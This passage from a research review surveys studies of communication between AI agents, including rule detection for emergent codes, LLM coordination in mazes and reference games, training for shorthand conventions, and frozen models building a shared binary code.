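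Separate training runs also seem to produce different codes, as the counting argument implies. The translator's performance on a given photograph with one run's code did not predict its performance on the same photograph with another's. Every newly trained team would therefore need its own translator.

A translator can be as hard to understand as the agents, so Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for explicit rules instead. Their program works as follows:

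1. It groups messages by a known property of the picture, such as the first shape.
2. Within each group, it finds positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. It records combinations of positions that vary together.
4. It discards positions that never change in any group.

The program was tested on ten speakers that described simple drawings of two shapes. For one version of the speakers, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed, and the program found six rules for the other three. One symbol in the third position, for example, went with a pair of hollow circles. No rule mentioned how the shapes were arranged, so the speakers had apparently not learned to report it, although the program would have missed a looser statistical link between the messages and the arrangement.

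The readable codes were not very good. Depending on how the agents processed the images, listeners found the right drawing only 24% to 36% of the time when the combination of shapes was new. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, they succeeded 94% to 95% of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The program still listed 12 to 25 rules per speaker, but for one speaker that the researchers examined, each rule linked a whole string of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding". A list like that has no grammar, so it doesn't help a reader with a string that isn't on it.

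The rules also show only positive signalling. Vanderplaetse and colleagues do not report inserting a symbol for "hollow circle" into another message to see whether the listener's choice changes, which would test whether the symbol has that meaning for the listener. Someone also has to decide beforehand which properties to look for, much as LAMARL's designers had to choose what the agents should report.

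Interpreting a code after the agents have learned it still requires human language data, but to train the reader's tools instead of the agents. Interpretation may be enough for someone who only monitors a team, but a new teammate must also send messages that the team understands. Neither study tested translation from English into the code.

### Sharing English without sharing a map

Pre-trained language models can already read and write English, so they might work well with new partners without further training. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. In the paired version, two agents each saw about half the cells and had to agree on every move. In the solo version, one model received both half-maps, so it had the pair's combined information without needing to communicate.

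Nearly every model did worse paired with a copy of itself than alone. Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones often lost the most. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the failures show a problem that knowing English doesn't solve. In one game, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way, so the mistake wasn't obvious at first. Both readings of "(1,2)" are valid English, and the choice between them is as arbitrary as the choice among the 24 codes for four objects.

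An agent can prevent this by stating its convention at the start. OpenAI's o3 usually began by defining its coordinates and asking for the information it lacked, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained only its symbols. Davidson and colleagues scored each game by the fraction of the shortest route the pair had covered, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route would score 0.75. When o3 and GPT-4.1-mini worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did.

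A single opening message from o3 also helped two copies of a weaker model that played the rest of the game. The message could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze. The longer the weaker models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped, perhaps because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. Like the written instruction in Hanabi, the opening message helped by settling a convention before problems arose.

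### Success without a shared history

People who repeatedly describe the same things to each other develop shorthand. "The one that looks like an orange dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur", which works because both partners remember the longer version. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models do the same by comparing 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs. In each pair, one partner described a tangram, an abstract figure, so that the other could find it among 20 pieces.

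The agents succeeded in 95.0% of rounds and people in 99.8%. The human pairs needed 3.9 turns per correct guess in their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session, and their descriptions shrank to about 30% of the original length. The agents needed about two turns throughout, and their descriptions stayed at about 90%. Turns averaged about 59 tokens for the agents and 7 for people.

Partners may use the same words because they have agreed on them or because the words suit the figure. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues matched rounds in which different pairs described the same figure at a similar point in the session. In the human recordings, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were almost seven times as high for real partners as for the matched strangers. For the agents, a shared expression appeared in 97.9% of turns with real partners and 98.2% with matched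 strangers.

This counts against the agents as a model of human conversation, but it is encouraging for ad hoc teamwork, because a description that does not depend on a shared history should work just as well with a newcomer. The drawback is that the text is much longer.

However, the study doesn't establish that a newcomer would do as well. All the agents were copies of GPT-5, and none of them played with a person. The measure could also hardly have shown a difference, because nearly any turn of 59 tokens will contain some shared expression. The agents' sessions were also shorter, because a game ended as soon as an agent gave away the target's label. As a result, each figure came up less than twice on average.

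### Teaching a speaker to use shorthand

Shorthand is useful as long as its intended listener can follow it. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model to develop shorthand during a conversation, without recordings of people doing so. They used Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model that accepts images, as the speaker. In simulated games with a listener model, it described each of four pictures five times, and both models could see everything from earlier in the game.

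At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target. Training made the shortest one that the listener understood more likely than any that was longer or failed. Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 7, 5 and 3 words, and the listener fails only on the shortest. Training then favors the five-word description over the other three. If the listener remembers an earlier description, three words may be enough the next time.

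The trained speaker then played with people, who saw the right answer after every guess. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained on success alone, though this may be partly because short messages take less time to read.

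Rewarding both success and short messages mattered. The speaker trained only on success was more accurate, but it wrote much longer messages, and with photographs they grew by 7% over the game. When training rewarded only short messages, a GPT-5-mini listener found the target hardly more often than by guessing.

About 125 people took part in these games. Apart from the picture game, these games provide some of the best evidence that reward can make a pre-trained model's messages more useful to strangers. Two features of the training probably helped. Training changed only the speaker, so the listener couldn't adapt to a private code. The speaker also learned a general habit of shortening rather than a fixed set of short names, so it could develop new names with each partner. The experiment didn't include a speaker trained from scratch, and it covered only games with four pictures.

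*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) has the same goal but trains models on examples from human conversation. The models became better at forming conventions in a repeated reference game, although their training did not include that kind of game.

### Two frozen models and an unfamiliar alphabet

Pre-trained models can also create a new code without any change to their weights. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, paired two models from different companies, with GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the listener. The speaker described strings of letters using only two other letters, so it could not use English. After each round, both models learned only whether the listener had chosen correctly. From time to time, a third language model separately rewrote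 each agent's instructions after reading that agent's recent games.

In the easier game, each object was a string of four letters from a set of eight, and a message had 12 positions, exactly enough to encode each letter in three. After 1,200 rounds, the listener identified 91% of new objects among eight candidates. A listener that noticed only repeated letters, without knowing the code, would have identified 59%.

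In the harder game, objects had three letters from a set of six, and messages had eight positions. Encoding each letter separately would take three positions per letter, or nine in total, so the agents had to treat the whole object as a number in base 6 and write it in binary. At first the best result was 11%, compared with about 6% expected without knowing the code. The same listener reached 97% when given the speaker's rule in writing.

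The listener could apply the rule but hadn't seen enough correct examples to discover it. Three are enough to identify such a rule about 69% of the time, but the listener's memory of 19 rounds contained only 1.2 on average. Anand and colleagues therefore kept successful rounds in memory for longer, penalised the speaker for using one message for two objects, and optimised the speaker first.

When Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions, only one of ten runs learned the whole rule. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them, all four runs did, and the listener identified 87% of new objects on average. A difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 times, but the four GPT-5.6 Sol runs shared a speaker that had already settled on its rule.

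These messages are strings such as "wpppwwwp", which mean nothing to a reader. But the successful instructions explain in plain English how to turn each string into a number and the number into letters. A person or a third model could learn the code by reading them, as the listener's score of 97% suggests.

The two players were less independent than they seem, because the same model rewrote both sets of instructions in each run. It may have produced the same solution each time, such as numbering the letters in the order listed. Using a different model to rewrite each player's instructions would be a fairer test of whether strangers can agree on a code.

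### A comparison that could settle the question

These studies answer different parts of the question, and differences in tasks, models and partners make it hard to combine them. A decisive experiment would compare four kinds of team on one task with many steps, such as the rescue game:

- agents trained from scratch, with a translator trained afterwards
- agents taught a small structured language, as in LAMARL
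- agents that start from a pre-trained language model and learn from reward
- the same pre-trained model without training on reward

The structured language would show how much of any advantage comes from a sensible vocabulary and how much from pre-training. The untrained model would show what reward adds, as the plain captioner did in the picture game.

Every method would receive the same human descriptions of game situations, which the from-scratch team would use only for its translator. As in the fair test proposed for LAMARL, the trained teams would get the same number of games and the same amount of compute, and the researchers would report the compute used for pre-training separately.

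To test whether outsiders can read the messages, researchers could show a message to people who have never seen the game and ask them which of several situations it describes. The wrong answers should include near misses, such as the right event in the wrong room, because errors of that kind barely lower a BLEU score. Detecting a difference as large as the one between the captioner and the best speaker in the picture game (78% and 86%) would take about 360 independent judgments per method.

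The new partners would include agents from other training runs, people, and a language model that wrote none of the training data. In some of the games, the program would replace each message with one that the same agent had sent in a different situation. Suppose one team takes 12 steps with its real messages and 13 with swapped ones, while another takes 14 and 20. The first team is faster, but the second team's messages have more effect on the agent that receives them. Part of the six-step slowdown could occur because the swapped messages contain false information, so the researchers would also need to test teams trained without a communication channel.

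The number of training runs matters more than the number of games. If success varies by 5 points from run to run, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods takes about 16 runs of each. The cases in the table used three to seven runs.

Finally, people should be free to phrase their own messages. Suppose the structured-language team did as well as the pre-trained team when people kept to the structured team's vocabulary, but fell behind when they used their own words. Pre-training would then be helping mainly by letting agents understand people, not by making the agents' own messages clearer.
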